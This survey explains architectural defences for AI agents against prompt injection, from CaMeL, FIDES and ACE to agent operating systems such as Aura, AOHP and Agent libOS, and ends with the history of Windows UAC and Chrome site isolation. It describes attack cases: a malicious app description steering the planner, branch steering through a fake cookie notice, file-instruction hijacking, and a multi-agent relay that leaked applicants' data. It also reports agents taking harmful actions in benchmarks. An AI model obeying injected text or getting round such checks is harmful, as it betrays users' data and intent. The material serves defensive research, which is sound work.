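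Some tasks need a compromise between these options. A user might ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner's next step depends on whether a request exists, but it does not need the text of the emails. FIDES can query the quarantined model for a yes or no and pass the answer to the planner. An attacker could make the answer false, but could not use a single bit to give the planner a new instruction. A second query extracts the event's date and names, which stay in a variable but may also be false.

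### Plans that ignore app descriptions

Both CaMeL and FIDES trust the descriptions of their tools. That is risky on a phone or a PC, where app developers write the descriptions. *ACE*, a design paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, demonstrated the danger on an earlier system called IsolateGPT. A malicious ride app's description included an instruction to leave out a rival app, and the planner followed it.

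ACE's planner writes its program without access to the list of apps the user has installed, using placeholder apps such as a file reader and an email sender. ACE then matches each placeholder to a real app, considering each pair separately so that one app's description cannot affect whether ACE chooses another. Each real app runs in its own container. A malicious description could still help get its app chosen for the task it describes, but it could not add a task to the plan.

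ACE also checks the labels before it runs any part of the program. In one example, the plan loads the user's bank details, labelled financial, and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data. ACE rejects the plan before opening the bank details. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a task can fail halfway. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds checks before the program runs. Some of these enforce the order of actions, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT reports the violation to the planner so that it can write a better plan.

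### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, which researchers combine with planted instructions to test security. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests by other teams found similar security but a much greater loss of task performance. The table includes reruns of CaMeL from *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted CaMeL's released code, and from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026).

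| System | Test | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo, all tasks | 29 of 97 (30%) without an attack | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL, in Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo banking tasks, two models | 18 of 48 runs (38%) on each model | None |
| FIDES, in Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo, all tasks, GPT-4o | 50% without an attack, averaging the four environments | None |
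| ACE, in Li, Mallick and colleagues | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | Used the right app in 84% of cases | 0 of 1,054 |

ACE's result is not comparable with the others because it comes from InjecAgent, a different benchmark with very simple simulated apps. InjecAgent tests whether the system calls the right app, not whether the answer is correct. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5, ACE called the right app in only about 60% of cases.

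In the FIDES tests, the same GPT-4o model without protection completed 84% of tasks on average, and 152 attacks succeeded against it. Adding the policy checks to this ordinary agent, without FIDES's variables, stopped the attacks but reduced completion to 42%. The variables therefore recovered some of the lost usefulness, but not most of it. FIDES also did better with a better planner, completing 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

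The reruns of CaMeL come from teams presenting competing designs, and the adaptation in *SecureClaw* may have lowered CaMeL's score, but the results point the same way. *Kairos* (2026), which enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the system, also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. Kairos itself completed 85.1%, slightly more than an unprotected agent, but 2.7% of attacks succeeded. A manufacturer might reasonably accept that trade-off for finding recipes but not for bank transfers.

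Garby and colleagues also looked at why the banking attacks fail. In 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never use, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. The other 47 are harder to stop because the plan already contains an action that suits the attack, and these are the cases where policies are most useful. For instance, an attacker who wants to steal money has a better chance when the user has asked the agent to make a payment.

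If none of 629 attacks succeeded against a trained defence, that would be weak evidence that it was secure, because an attacker could try different wording. CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter, labels and policies being correct, not on how an attack is worded.

### Planning for a screen in advance

An agent that operates apps through the screen normally takes a new screenshot after every action. CaMeL's planner can't look at screenshots, because any of them might contain hostile text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens before the task starts.

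The planner writes a program with branches. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, another query checks whether the description matches what the planner expected, and the interpreter chooses a branch. For example, if a cookie notice is open, the program closes it before continuing. The quarantined model also finds the position of each button, but it cannot add an action to the program.

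This takes a lot of preparation. The AgentDojo plans contained about five tool calls and four branches on average, while the screen plans contained about 41 calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of a screen plan was alternatives the agent did not need in a given run. The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

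The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically graded tasks. With isolation, it completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when any success in five attempts counted. The higher figure assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. This is difficult on a real computer, where a failed attempt may already have changed files or sent a message.

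CaMeL's data policies are also hard to apply to agents that operate a screen, because a click has no recipient or amount for a policy to check. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out, so their version guarantees only that the agent follows a path the planner wrote.

An attacker can still influence which path the agent takes, a method called branch steering. In one test, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step to close cookie notices, so the quarantined model found the fake one and the agent clicked it, which opened the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped this attack for one type of advertisement but not another. In a second test, small changes to an advertisement's pixels fooled both the quarantined model and a separate model checking its answers.

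Branch steering is still more limited than ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker has to find a useful action already in the plan. An attacker can easily predict that a plan will include closing a cookie notice, but redirecting a bank transfer would probably require several false answers in the right order.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

Sometimes the untrusted text has to determine the plan. A user may ask an assistant to do today's tasks from a to-do app, or to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file. The planner cannot write the right program if those tasks or instructions are hidden from it.

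Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the sequence of actions depends on data the agent has to read. It did in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. How much separation limits an assistant therefore depends heavily on what people use it for.

The planner can also bypass the restriction by accident. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a banking task that said to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The loop did what the task asked, and the file's text stayed out of the planner's input. But anyone who could edit the file could now control the program's tool calls, and two attacks succeeded.

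One possible solution is endorsement, in which the program explicitly marks a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, and reviewers can see where it does so. Garby and colleagues built this into an agent called Randori. On the banking tasks, Randori completed roughly twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies enabled, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

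Labels cannot distinguish the genuine bill from the false one in such a case because both come from the same untrusted file. The software would have to judge whether the bill is plausible, or the user would have to check it. Garby and colleagues found similar unresolved cases in evaluations of four separate systems, which suggests a limit of the method rather than a fault in one design. For payments, showing the user the recipient and the amount still seems necessary.

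### Policies and approvals

CaMeL can enforce a policy only after someone has written it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, is enthusiastic about the design but worries about requiring ordinary users to write security rules, which he finds difficult himself after two decades in application security. Unlike a company, a family sharing a tablet cannot employ a specialist to write the rules.

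Good defaults could replace much of the manual labeling. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, so nobody had to label each message. An operating system could do the same with shared folders, calendar events and group chats. These defaults would sometimes be wrong, because a sender may be happy for other people to read an email, and a user may have a good reason to forward a message to a doctor or a lawyer.

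When the policy doesn't fit, the system has to refuse the action or ask the user. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that frequent requests would tire people, as Apple does about Siri's confirmations. Labels make the requests more informative. Instead of just asking Ana whether to send an email, the system could tell her that the address came from notes Chen edited and that the recipient is not among the document's permitted readers. Labels can also make requests less frequent, since the system can send the document to Bob without asking. It is unclear how often people would see these requests in everyday use, because AgentDojo's tasks are simulated and don't include years of anyone's ordinary mail.

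### A correct plan with a false result

Hostile text can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, as it can with Siri. This doesn't change the plan or send data to the wrong person, so neither label rule has failed.

The same can happen in Bob's case. Suppose Chen replaces the project budget's title in the notes with the title of another document that Ana and Bob may both read. The recipient check passes, and Bob gets the wrong document. If Chen instead uses the title of Ana's private diary, the permitted readers are {Ana} ∩ {Ana, Bob, Chen} = {Ana}, so the system refuses to send it to Bob. The labels therefore limit the harm from a false answer but do not ensure that the answer is correct.

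A policy can require trusted details as well as a trusted plan. This would be reasonable for changing a password or choosing who receives a payment, but it would make most summaries impossible. The system could instead mark a summary as coming from untrusted emails and link to them. Training also helps, because a quarantined model that usually ignores injected instructions will give fewer false answers, even though the tools' security does not depend on it.

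Willison also warned in 2023 that a false answer could trick the person reading it. The quarantined model might produce a message telling the user to copy private text into a website. The user would do this without the agent, so no policy on the agent's tools can stop it.

### Leaks that labels miss

Labels can miss information revealed by which branch a program takes. For example, a program might set a public value to "yes" and change it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is below a certain amount. If the balance is high, the value stays "yes" and keeps its public label, although anyone who sees it can infer that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues identified this kind of leak in CaMeL, which updates a value's label only on the branch that the program takes.

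FIDES deliberately does not block such indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them all would be too restrictive, since the agent could do almost nothing publicly visible after using private data. This is practical for an assistant, because the planner writes the program and an outside attacker usually can't arrange its branches. It is less safe if the planner makes a mistake or is malicious. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that designs of this kind trust the user, the planner's model and the tools' code, so all three belong to the trusted computing base.

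Using Python also makes guarantees harder to establish. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) cites features such as errors that change the order in which a program runs. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that its interpreter tracks labels correctly, except where the program explicitly endorses data. Models have had less training on this language than on Python, which is probably why Randori failed some tasks.

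Labels also have to stay attached to data when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents that each used CaMeL without data policies. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent notifications. The database contained an injected instruction, which the first two agents handled as untrusted data. But the coordinator included it in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

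The new method sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the new method. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

### What an operating system would have to supply

In a benchmark, researchers can decide which text is untrusted and write wrappers that label it. An assistant on a real device would need the operating system and its apps to provide those labels. Windows access control lists do not record whether a paragraph in a file came from the owner or from a web page. If an agent copies that paragraph into a new file, the lists don't restrict it according to its source.

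| Data | Labels the assistant needs | Where they could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Who supplied the contents, and who may read them | The app that saved the file, the website it came from, sharing settings |
| Messages | The sender, whether that identity is verified, and the recipients | Mail servers and messaging apps |
| Screen regions | Which app drew the region, and whether a stranger wrote the text in it | The window system for the app, and the app itself for the text |
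| Results from another agent | The labels of everything that agent used | The system service that connects the agents |

Mail servers can check that a message came from a given address, but the person using that address may be an attacker or may have forwarded an attacker's text. The label should therefore describe only the message's origin, and the policy should specify what someone at that address may influence.

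The screen is the hardest input to label, because a screenshot doesn't record where its contents came from, as on the Doubao phone. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) discusses masking parts of the screen that may contain an injection and showing the planner a named placeholder instead. The planner could then locate a chat message without reading it. But to mask the right area, the software would usually need the app's developer to mark which parts a stranger could have written.

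App developers should not have complete control over the labels either, because a malicious app could mark an advertisement as the user's own writing. The operating system could prevent this by adding the app's identity to the labels and by letting an app lower the trust level of its data but not raise it above the app's own.

The final check has to be outside the agent, at a point that every route to the action must pass through. CaMeL's interpreter can check its own calls, but it can't protect the file if the agent can also open a command shell and send it from there, much like the coding agents that Li, Huang and colleagues tested. Flowsh puts the label check in the shell. An operating system would have to apply the same check to network connections, the clipboard, shared files and simulated taps, or the data could lose its label when an agent moved it through another app.

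Adding all this to an existing system would be a large retrofit, because years of files and messages have no reliable labels. Treating them as untrusted would make the assistant refuse or question much of what people ask it to do, while treating them as trusted would give an old hostile email the same authority as the user's own notes. Declared functions, such as Apple's App Intents and Google's AppFunctions, would be easier to start with, because the operating system already handles each call and its details. Apple and Google could add an origin label to those details while relatively few apps depend on the current formats, and then require the label for payments and messages.

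## Operating systems designed for agents from the start: Aura, AOHP and agent kernels

Adding origin labels to Windows, Android or iOS means working around years of apps and files that have none. Several research groups have instead designed systems for agents from the beginning. Aura, from Tsinghua University, is a clean-slate design for phones. Its designers started from the protections they wanted, without trying to keep every old interface. AOHP modifies Android and keeps its existing apps. AgenticOS, Agent libOS and AgentKernel are less tied to phones, and control agents through narrow, explicit permissions.

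### A planner, app agents and a checkpoint

Zou and colleagues designed Aura in response to the weaknesses they found in the Doubao phone, where one assistant could read the screen and tap in other companies' apps. Aura divides this power among three kinds of component:

- The system agent receives the user's request, breaks it into steps and chooses an app for each step. It has privileges from the phone's manufacturer but cannot operate other companies' apps.
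- App agents carry out the steps. Each runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs. Some are simple tools, such as a calculator, while others use a model of their own to work out how to do the step.
- The Agent Kernel carries all messages between the agents and can refuse them. It is an extra module and does not replace the phone's ordinary kernel.

The Agent Kernel would run in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the system cannot read. When the phone starts, each piece of startup software checks the next one's signature. If somebody has altered the Agent Kernel, it does not load, and the phone works without agent functions.

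### A train booking passes through four protections

Suppose a user asks for a train ticket for tomorrow morning and wants the departure time sent to a friend. The system agent plans one step for a rail app and another for a messaging app.

Before either app's agent receives anything, the Agent Kernel checks its Agent Identity Card. A registry run by phone makers and other companies issues the card, which joins three items under one signature:

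card = Sign(ID ‖ K ‖ S_max)

ID identifies the developer, the app and the user's account. K is the agent's public key, and S_max lists all the permissions and internet addresses the agent may ever use. An imitation rail app could copy the real app's icon, which was enough to fool Doubao, but not the private key that matches K. The protection still depends on the registry rejecting any fraudster who applies for a card under a convincing name.

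The second protection filters inputs. Before the request goes to a model in the cloud, pattern rules look for details such as card numbers, and a small model on the phone looks for less regular ones, such as home addresses. If either finds any, the user can approve sending them, remove them or stop the request. When the rail app returns its timetable, its agent signs the result so that the Agent Kernel can verify where it came from.

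The signature identifies the app but not who wrote each part of the result, so an advertisement or a passenger's comment could still contain an injected instruction. Aura relies on spotlighting, which marks the result as data, and sandwiching, which repeats the safety rules at the end of the input. Both methods work only if the model follows the marking and the rules. Aura's planner also reads the marked text, whereas CaMeL's planner never sees untrusted text.

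Aura tags the user's own words as verified, and text from websites, other apps and the clipboard as tainted. This is meant to limit the damage when an injection gets past the filter. As in CaMeL, the tag carries over to anything the agent derives from the data. It also stays with the data in long-term memory, so a false claim saved from a website is still tainted when the agent retrieves it later. Before using a tainted value in a sensitive action, the system shows it to the user, and only the user's approval removes the tag. Here the journey and the price came from the rail app, so the user would have to confirm them before paying.

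This rule is hard to apply to a language model because any part of the input can influence any part of the output. If the software taints everything the system agent writes after reading a result, the user will have to answer many confirmation requests. If it taints less, an attacker's text may pass as the agent's own conclusion. Aura treats the system agent's internal state as verified, even though that agent reads tainted results. Zou and colleagues do not give a method for tracing the influence. The system agent also compares its plan with the original request, to notice if booking a ticket has turned into installing an app, but an injection that changed the plan could also affect this comparison.

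The last protection applies when an agent tries to do something sensitive, such as paying, reading contacts, installing software or sending data over the internet. The Agent Kernel pauses the action and makes several checks:

1. It compares the permissions needed for the step, P_req, with the agent's card. If P_req ⊆ S_max is false, it refuses. If the card allows a permission that the agent does not yet hold, it asks the user.
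2. For an internet connection, it checks that the address is on the app's signed list.
3. It checks whether any detail of the action is tainted.
4. It gives the request, the history and the proposed action to another language model, the validator, which either lets the action proceed or refers it to the user.

The Agent Kernel then records the action in an encrypted log on the phone. The address check would stop the rail app from sending data to an unknown server, but it would not stop a message to the wrong friend, because the messaging app uses the same servers for every recipient.

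Manufacturers could also turn on a faster mode. Once the validator has approved one type of action, later actions of that type go ahead immediately while the validator checks them in the background. If it finds a problem, it withdraws the permission and warns the user, but by then the agent may already have read the contacts or sent the data.

### Aura's evaluation against Doubao

Zou and colleagues gave Aura the same 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench that they gave Doubao.

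| | Doubao, standard | Doubao, Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| High-risk tasks with a harmful action | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| Average time for a low-risk task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

The revised paper's introduction still gives Doubao's rate of harmful actions as "over 50%", but the abstract gives about 40%, which matches the counts.

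The improvement is large even for such a small test. Two failures in 45 tasks are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15%, which is still well below Doubao's result. But the tests do not show that Aura is better at resisting strangers' instructions, because Doubao had already resisted all ten prompt injections. Its failures were in other areas, such as ethical compliance, where the standard version failed nine of the 15 tasks, and private information, where it failed seven of the 13.

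The two systems also differed in more than architecture. Doubao was a product operating existing apps on a real phone, while Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock app functions that the researchers had written. They also used different models, with Aura using Google's Gemini 3 Flash for both the system agent and the app agents. If Gemini is more likely to refuse harmful requests than Doubao's model, some of the improvement comes from the model rather than the architecture.

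In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked the agent to comment on a post that contained hate speech. Doubao posted an approving comment, but Aura's social media agent recognised the hate speech and refused. The researchers controlled that app agent, whereas on a real phone its behaviour would depend on the social media company.

Aura is faster because it doesn't have to upload and interpret a screenshot after every tap. A function that reports "failed" is also harder to misread than a small warning on the screen. Real functions would still be slower than mock ones when they had to wait for a company's server.

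A fairer test would run Gemini 3 Flash with the same mock functions but without the Agent Kernel, then add the four protections one at a time. Zou and colleagues do not report such a test. Their results are good evidence that an agent works better when every app cooperates, but they do not show how much security the Agent Kernel adds.

The protections also caused one of Aura's two failures on low-risk tasks, when the validator misclassified a harmless action as dangerous. In the other failure, the system agent misread a success message and repeated the same call until it ran out of time.

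### AOHP keeps Android's apps

AOHP, the Android Open Harness Project, is a separate version of Android built from its open-source code (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, *AOHP*, 2026). It does not need every developer to write an app agent. An agent can use an app's programming interface or a command if there is one. Otherwise it gets a structured description of the screen, or the rendered picture if that is all the app provides. AOHP also runs apps on virtual displays and saves brief notifications that an agent might miss.

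AOHP's information-flow control mainly protects private data. Before the agent reads a screen, file or message, AOHP replaces sensitive details with references that give only their type, such as "payment card" or "home address", and keeps the real values in a vault. To pay for something, the agent asks a trusted system component to enter the card number. The component checks the policy and may ask the user for approval. AOHP also tracks copies of the data and checks them again before they leave the system.

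An injected instruction could still change the agent's plan, but the agent would have no card number to reveal. An attacker would have to get the system to release the number to the wrong place, and the policy could block this or the user could notice the destination. The inbox attack described at the beginning would be much less dangerous, provided AOHP recognised the private document as sensitive.

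Sensitive data is harder to identify in existing apps. Developers can mark sensitive fields, but when they haven't, AOHP has to infer which ones are sensitive. A card number has a recognisable format, but a paragraph about somebody's illness may look like any other text.

To test performance, Zhao and colleagues ran the OpenClaw agent on AOHP and on standard Android. They wrote 30 tasks in six categories, such as creating a calendar event, combining information from several apps, or waiting for a text message and acting on it. The average completion rate, which includes partial credit, was 75.56% on AOHP and 54.44% on standard Android. The agent fully completed 20 tasks on AOHP and 13 on standard Android.

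The agent completed 11 tasks on both standard Android and AOHP. For these tasks, AOHP reduced the total time from 33.9 to 18.9 minutes and the number of tokens from 7.1 million to 3.4 million. The agent completed two other tasks on standard Android that it did not fully complete on AOHP. The researchers wrote the tasks to test the abilities AOHP was designed to improve, so the gains may be smaller in everyday use.

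These figures don't measure security. To test it, the researchers built a payment app with its sensitive fields already marked and ran five checks. AOHP passed all five: it hid the sensitive details, allowed ordinary actions without interruption, required consent for payments, refused requests outside its policy, and removed private details from notifications.

These checks show that the mechanism can work when an app's developer has labelled the data correctly. They do not measure how often AOHP would miss private information in an ordinary app, or whether a determined attacker could get around it. Even taken together, the results do not show that AOHP completes 75.56% of tasks securely.

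A system that keeps existing apps also keeps their anti-automation measures. Zhao and colleagues list support for these apps as future work. On the Doubao phone, such measures blocked the assistant from WeChat within days.

### Permissions that name one action

Capability-based systems control permissions with capabilities, which in operating systems are unforgeable tokens for particular actions. CaMeL uses the same word for its data labels. In a capability-based system, the user in Hardy's confused-deputy example would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user did not have. The same principle could stop instructions in an email from using an assistant's access to the user's documents.

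*AgenticOS*, by engineers from Tencent and a university colleague, applies this to the functions an agent can call. Before it starts, the agent must submit a manifest of its inputs, outputs, internet addresses and tools. A component called Weaver then builds an environment containing only the functions the manifest covers. If the manifest for an inbox summary lists only the mail, the environment has no function for opening documents or sending messages, so the agent can't carry out an injected instruction to do either.

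The agent calls narrow functions that fetch a declared document or send a structured message, instead of general operations such as opening any file or starting any program. A gateway outside the agent's environment makes the connections and keeps the passwords. A combination of permitted functions can still leak data, as in the inbox attack, so *AgenticOS* also labels data and examines the whole chain of calls.

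Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, considers agents that install skills or write new tools for themselves. In many agent systems, a new tool also brings new access. Agent libOS separates the two, so an agent may learn how to push code to a server without gaining permission to use that server. Each action has to satisfy all of the following conditions:

- The agent has a capability for the action, and the action falls within any limits set for the current task.
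- A fixed policy or the user approves it.
- The agent has enough of its budget left, for example for model calls or computing time.
- If data leaves the system, its labels permit that recipient, or the user has approved this one transfer.

An action without the required capability stays blocked even if the user approves it. This is stricter than an ordinary confirmation dialog, where an attacker may need only a hurried "yes" from the user.

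Agent libOS also records what it is about to do before it contacts an outside service. If it crashes before the answer arrives, it marks the result as unknown and does not automatically retry, because a payment or message may already have gone through.

Zhang built Agent libOS and ran 33 scripted tasks, some of which tried to gain extra access through new skills, tools or child processes. Agent libOS performed 119 actions, none of them unauthorised, and blocked no permitted ones. With a simple tool wrapper that lacked these checks, 20 of 29 actions were unauthorised. Removing the separation between processes' memory allowed two unauthorised actions, and removing the limits on what child processes inherit allowed one. Unlike Aura's evaluation, these tests show what individual protections contribute, although scripted tasks show little about how a real model would behave.

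Zhang also ran 12 longer tasks with a real model, including one in which the agent had to issue a refund and ignore an instruction planted in a customer portal. The agent completed all 12 safely, but with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be above 20%.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, extend Aura's four protections to agents on ordinary computers. An agent can reach its model, tools and stored data only through three adapters. A tool's permissions are the intersection of what the developer, the operator and the current context allow:

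S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

If the developer allows a tool to read and delete files, but the operator allows it only to read, the tool can only read. AgentKernel also passes these limits to the ordinary kernel before the tool starts. This is meant to stop the tool from evading its limits by starting another program. Li, Huang and colleagues' tests of coding agents also exposed this gap.

The three proposals differ in what they ask users to trust and in how much of the design exists.

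| Design | Trusted computing base | What exists | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticOS | A small isolation kernel, a more complex policy checker, Weaver, the shared function library, the gateway and whoever approves manifests | A conceptual architecture, without a prototype or measurements | Slow leaks through timing, length or wording; agents whose code differs from their stated purpose; wrong decisions by the policy checker |
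| Agent libOS | The runtime, service connectors, human approvers, Python, the database and the host operating system | A working runtime, with scripted and real-model tests | Text that changes the model's plan; a trusted recipient who passes data on; irreversible actions; attacks that only a kernel-grade sandbox would stop |
| AgentKernel | The identity registry, the local security kernel and the code for all four protections, on top of the ordinary kernel | A detailed architecture and security analysis; the paper's list of contributions has no experiments | Access to models, tools or data by a route outside the three adapters |

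Zou and colleagues point out that AgentKernel's three adapters do not make its trusted computing base small, because a component with a narrow interface can still contain a lot of code that has to be correct. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to verify. So far, only AgenticOS's innermost kernel seems likely to meet that requirement, but the larger policy checker determines what an agent may do.

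### Structured interfaces need willing app makers

Aura's agents call declared functions instead of tapping the screen, so Aura can enforce rules that Doubao could not. It can do this only for apps whose makers provide the functions.

Zou and colleagues hope that apps will start competing to carry out users' requests instead of for their attention. This could appeal to a ride company that earns money from each booking, but a shopping app that sells advertisements has more to lose. The makers of more than 100 apps refused to let Doubao control the apps' screens, and some might refuse to offer declared functions for the same commercial reasons. But Alipay opened merchants' services to its own agent, so whether companies cooperate depends partly on the terms and on which agent is involved.

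Aura also relies heavily on the developers who do join. The system agent and the Agent Kernel do not have access to all the data inside an app, so they may approve a command to post a comment without being able to check what the comment replies to. App agents are supposed to catch such problems with their own filters, but a developer may build these badly or have other priorities. A shopping agent could recommend whatever earns its developer the most money, and its signature would only prove where the recommendation came from.

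Whoever runs the registry could remove a malicious agent from every phone, but could also keep out a competitor. Google's control over certification has already raised this concern in Europe.

### Checks that are themselves language models

Several of these protections depend on models that can make mistakes. In Aura, models write the plan, work out which permissions it needs, find some of the personal details and judge the final action. The validator reads the task history, which may include the attacker's text. An injection that misleads the planner might therefore also mislead the validator, especially if both use the same model.

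Aura's fixed rules limit the damage a mistake can do, because no model can add an address to a signed card or give an app more than its maximum permissions. Within those limits, the validator can still let an action proceed without asking the user, so if it wrongly approves a harmful action, there may be nothing left to stop it.

Zhang gives such models less power. Agent libOS has an optional classifier that can send a request to the user or stop the system from approving it automatically, but it cannot grant a missing permission. A false alarm interrupts the user, and the fixed checks still apply if the classifier misses an attack. This seems a better role for a fallible model, since an attacker who gets it to classify an action as safe gains nothing unless the other rules already allow that action.

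Fixed rules are limited because somebody has to decide what each task needs, as with Microsoft's containers. *AgenticOS* lets a model write the manifest for new skills, but people or software still have to review it. Approving a short list of functions may be easier than predicting everything an agent might do, but few phone users will want to read such a list before every task.

### A new system, a fork or an extra layer

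AgenticOS would require the biggest change, because existing software could not run unmodified inside an agent's environment. *AgenticOS* proposes moving functions over one at a time, such as running tests or preparing a report, while people keep using ordinary apps. Aura needs signed app agents, a shared registry and hardware support before its protections can work together. Both designs can leave out dangerous old interfaces, but they offer users little until enough developers take part, a problem that earlier clean-slate systems also faced.

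A fork such as AOHP starts with Android's apps and hardware support. It can change system services that app developers cannot, and a manufacturer could put it on a phone. Its maintainers would have to keep adding Android's security fixes, and old apps would still provide poorly labelled data. The user would get a useful agent sooner, but with weaker assurance of security and privacy in apps that had not changed.

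Agent libOS needs no new phone or kernel, so a company can run it on its existing computers and let it control selected tools. But it protects only actions that go through its runtime. Zhang warns that a separately authorised program could still use Git, a tool for managing code, with the full authority of the computer's user. AgentKernel has the same weakness if an agent keeps a password or a direct connection that bypasses the adapters. Anyone installing such a layer therefore also has to find and close the old routes around it.

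Apple and Google could combine these approaches. Unlike university researchers, they already have declared functions, signed apps and control over the operating system. They could require a signed identity for each agent, keep private values in a vault, and apply strict permissions to payments and messages first. The assistant could still use apps without declared functions through the screen, but with fewer permissions and more frequent confirmations. This would give developers a reason to add the functions while keeping the assistant useful in the meantime.

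## Does it cost less to build security in early? Evidence from earlier systems

Aura, AgenticOS and the other new agent systems rest on an old belief that some protections have to be in place before apps and users arrive. Many of the ideas behind this belief come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who had worked on the Multics operating system. They listed eight design principles, including least privilege, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, so one forgotten route can defeat it. Psychological acceptability means making protections easy enough that people routinely use them correctly.

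Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until somebody grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because when a system wrongly refuses access, the user complains and someone corrects it, but when it wrongly allows access, nobody may notice.

The principles don't say what it costs to follow them late. For that, the best evidence comes from companies that tried.

### The steps of the argument

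| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some protections depend on an interface, such as the way programs open files | Feasibility | Engineers add the protection without changing the interface |
| Once apps and users rely on an interface, changing it breaks them | Cost | Old software keeps working, or developers can update it cheaply |
| Attackers use the weakness until the change is complete | Exposure | Few attacks happen in the meantime, or a temporary measure stops them |
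| Designers should therefore settle these interfaces first | Conclusion | Early designers cannot tell which protections they will need |

The argument has little force for protections that other developers' software hardly touches, such as the encryption Microsoft added to Recall.

A modest conclusion from this evidence is that adding protection late costs more and leaves users exposed for longer. Raghavan and Schneier come closer to saying that some protections cannot be added later at all when they call integrity an architecture and not a feature.

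### Windows accounts and User Account Control

Windows NT, released in 1993, already had standard accounts, whose programs cannot change the system, but most people at home did not use them. Windows made the first account on a PC an administrator, and in early 2008 about 75% of machines still had a single account with full rights, according to Fathi's *User Account Control*, a post on Microsoft's engineering blog. Because developers wrote their programs for such accounts, the programs came to depend on administrator rights, often unintentionally, as a Microsoft article also titled *User Account Control* explains.

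Microsoft tried to change this with Windows Vista, released to the public in January 2007. Its User Account Control (UAC) gives an administrator two access tokens at login, one with ordinary rights and one with full rights. Programs normally run with the ordinary token. When a program needs full rights, Windows switches to a protected screen, which other programs cannot imitate, and prompts the user to approve or refuse. When some older programs tried to write to system folders, Vista redirected the files to a private copy so the programs would keep working.

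In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt, and 775,312 different programs caused them. By August 2008 the number of programs had fallen 78%, to 168,149. After Vista's first major update, the share of sessions with a prompt fell to a third. Part of this decline may have come from people installing less software as their PCs got older, but Fathi mainly credits developers who updated their programs. Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts.

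Users found the prompts tiresome. Home administrators approved 89% of them in Vista and 91% after the update. Most of the programs were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But in a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. When Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7, 83% could give those details. Microsoft also reduced the number of prompts. By default, Windows 7 no longer prompted users when they changed Windows' own settings, as Microsoft explained in a later post.

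UAC is good evidence that security costs more to add later, and it shows that a default can be as hard to change as an interface. Microsoft had built standard accounts early, but most people used administrator accounts, and software came to depend on them. Users' exposure in the meantime is harder to measure. Home users had run as administrators since at least Windows XP in 2001, but Fathi does not estimate how many infections standard accounts would have prevented.

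The retrofit also stopped short of the user's own files, which programs with ordinary rights can still open without a prompt.

### Five years to separate websites in Chrome

Google considered security from the start when it designed its Chrome browser, released in 2008. Chrome ran web pages in sandboxed processes, so a page that exploited a bug in the browser could not easily install malware. But one process could hold pages from several websites. If a malicious page included a frame from the user's email site, an attacker who took over the process could read the user's email.

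Chrome's Site Isolation gives each website its own process. The browser's main process records which site each of these processes belongs to and refuses requests for another site's cookies or saved passwords.

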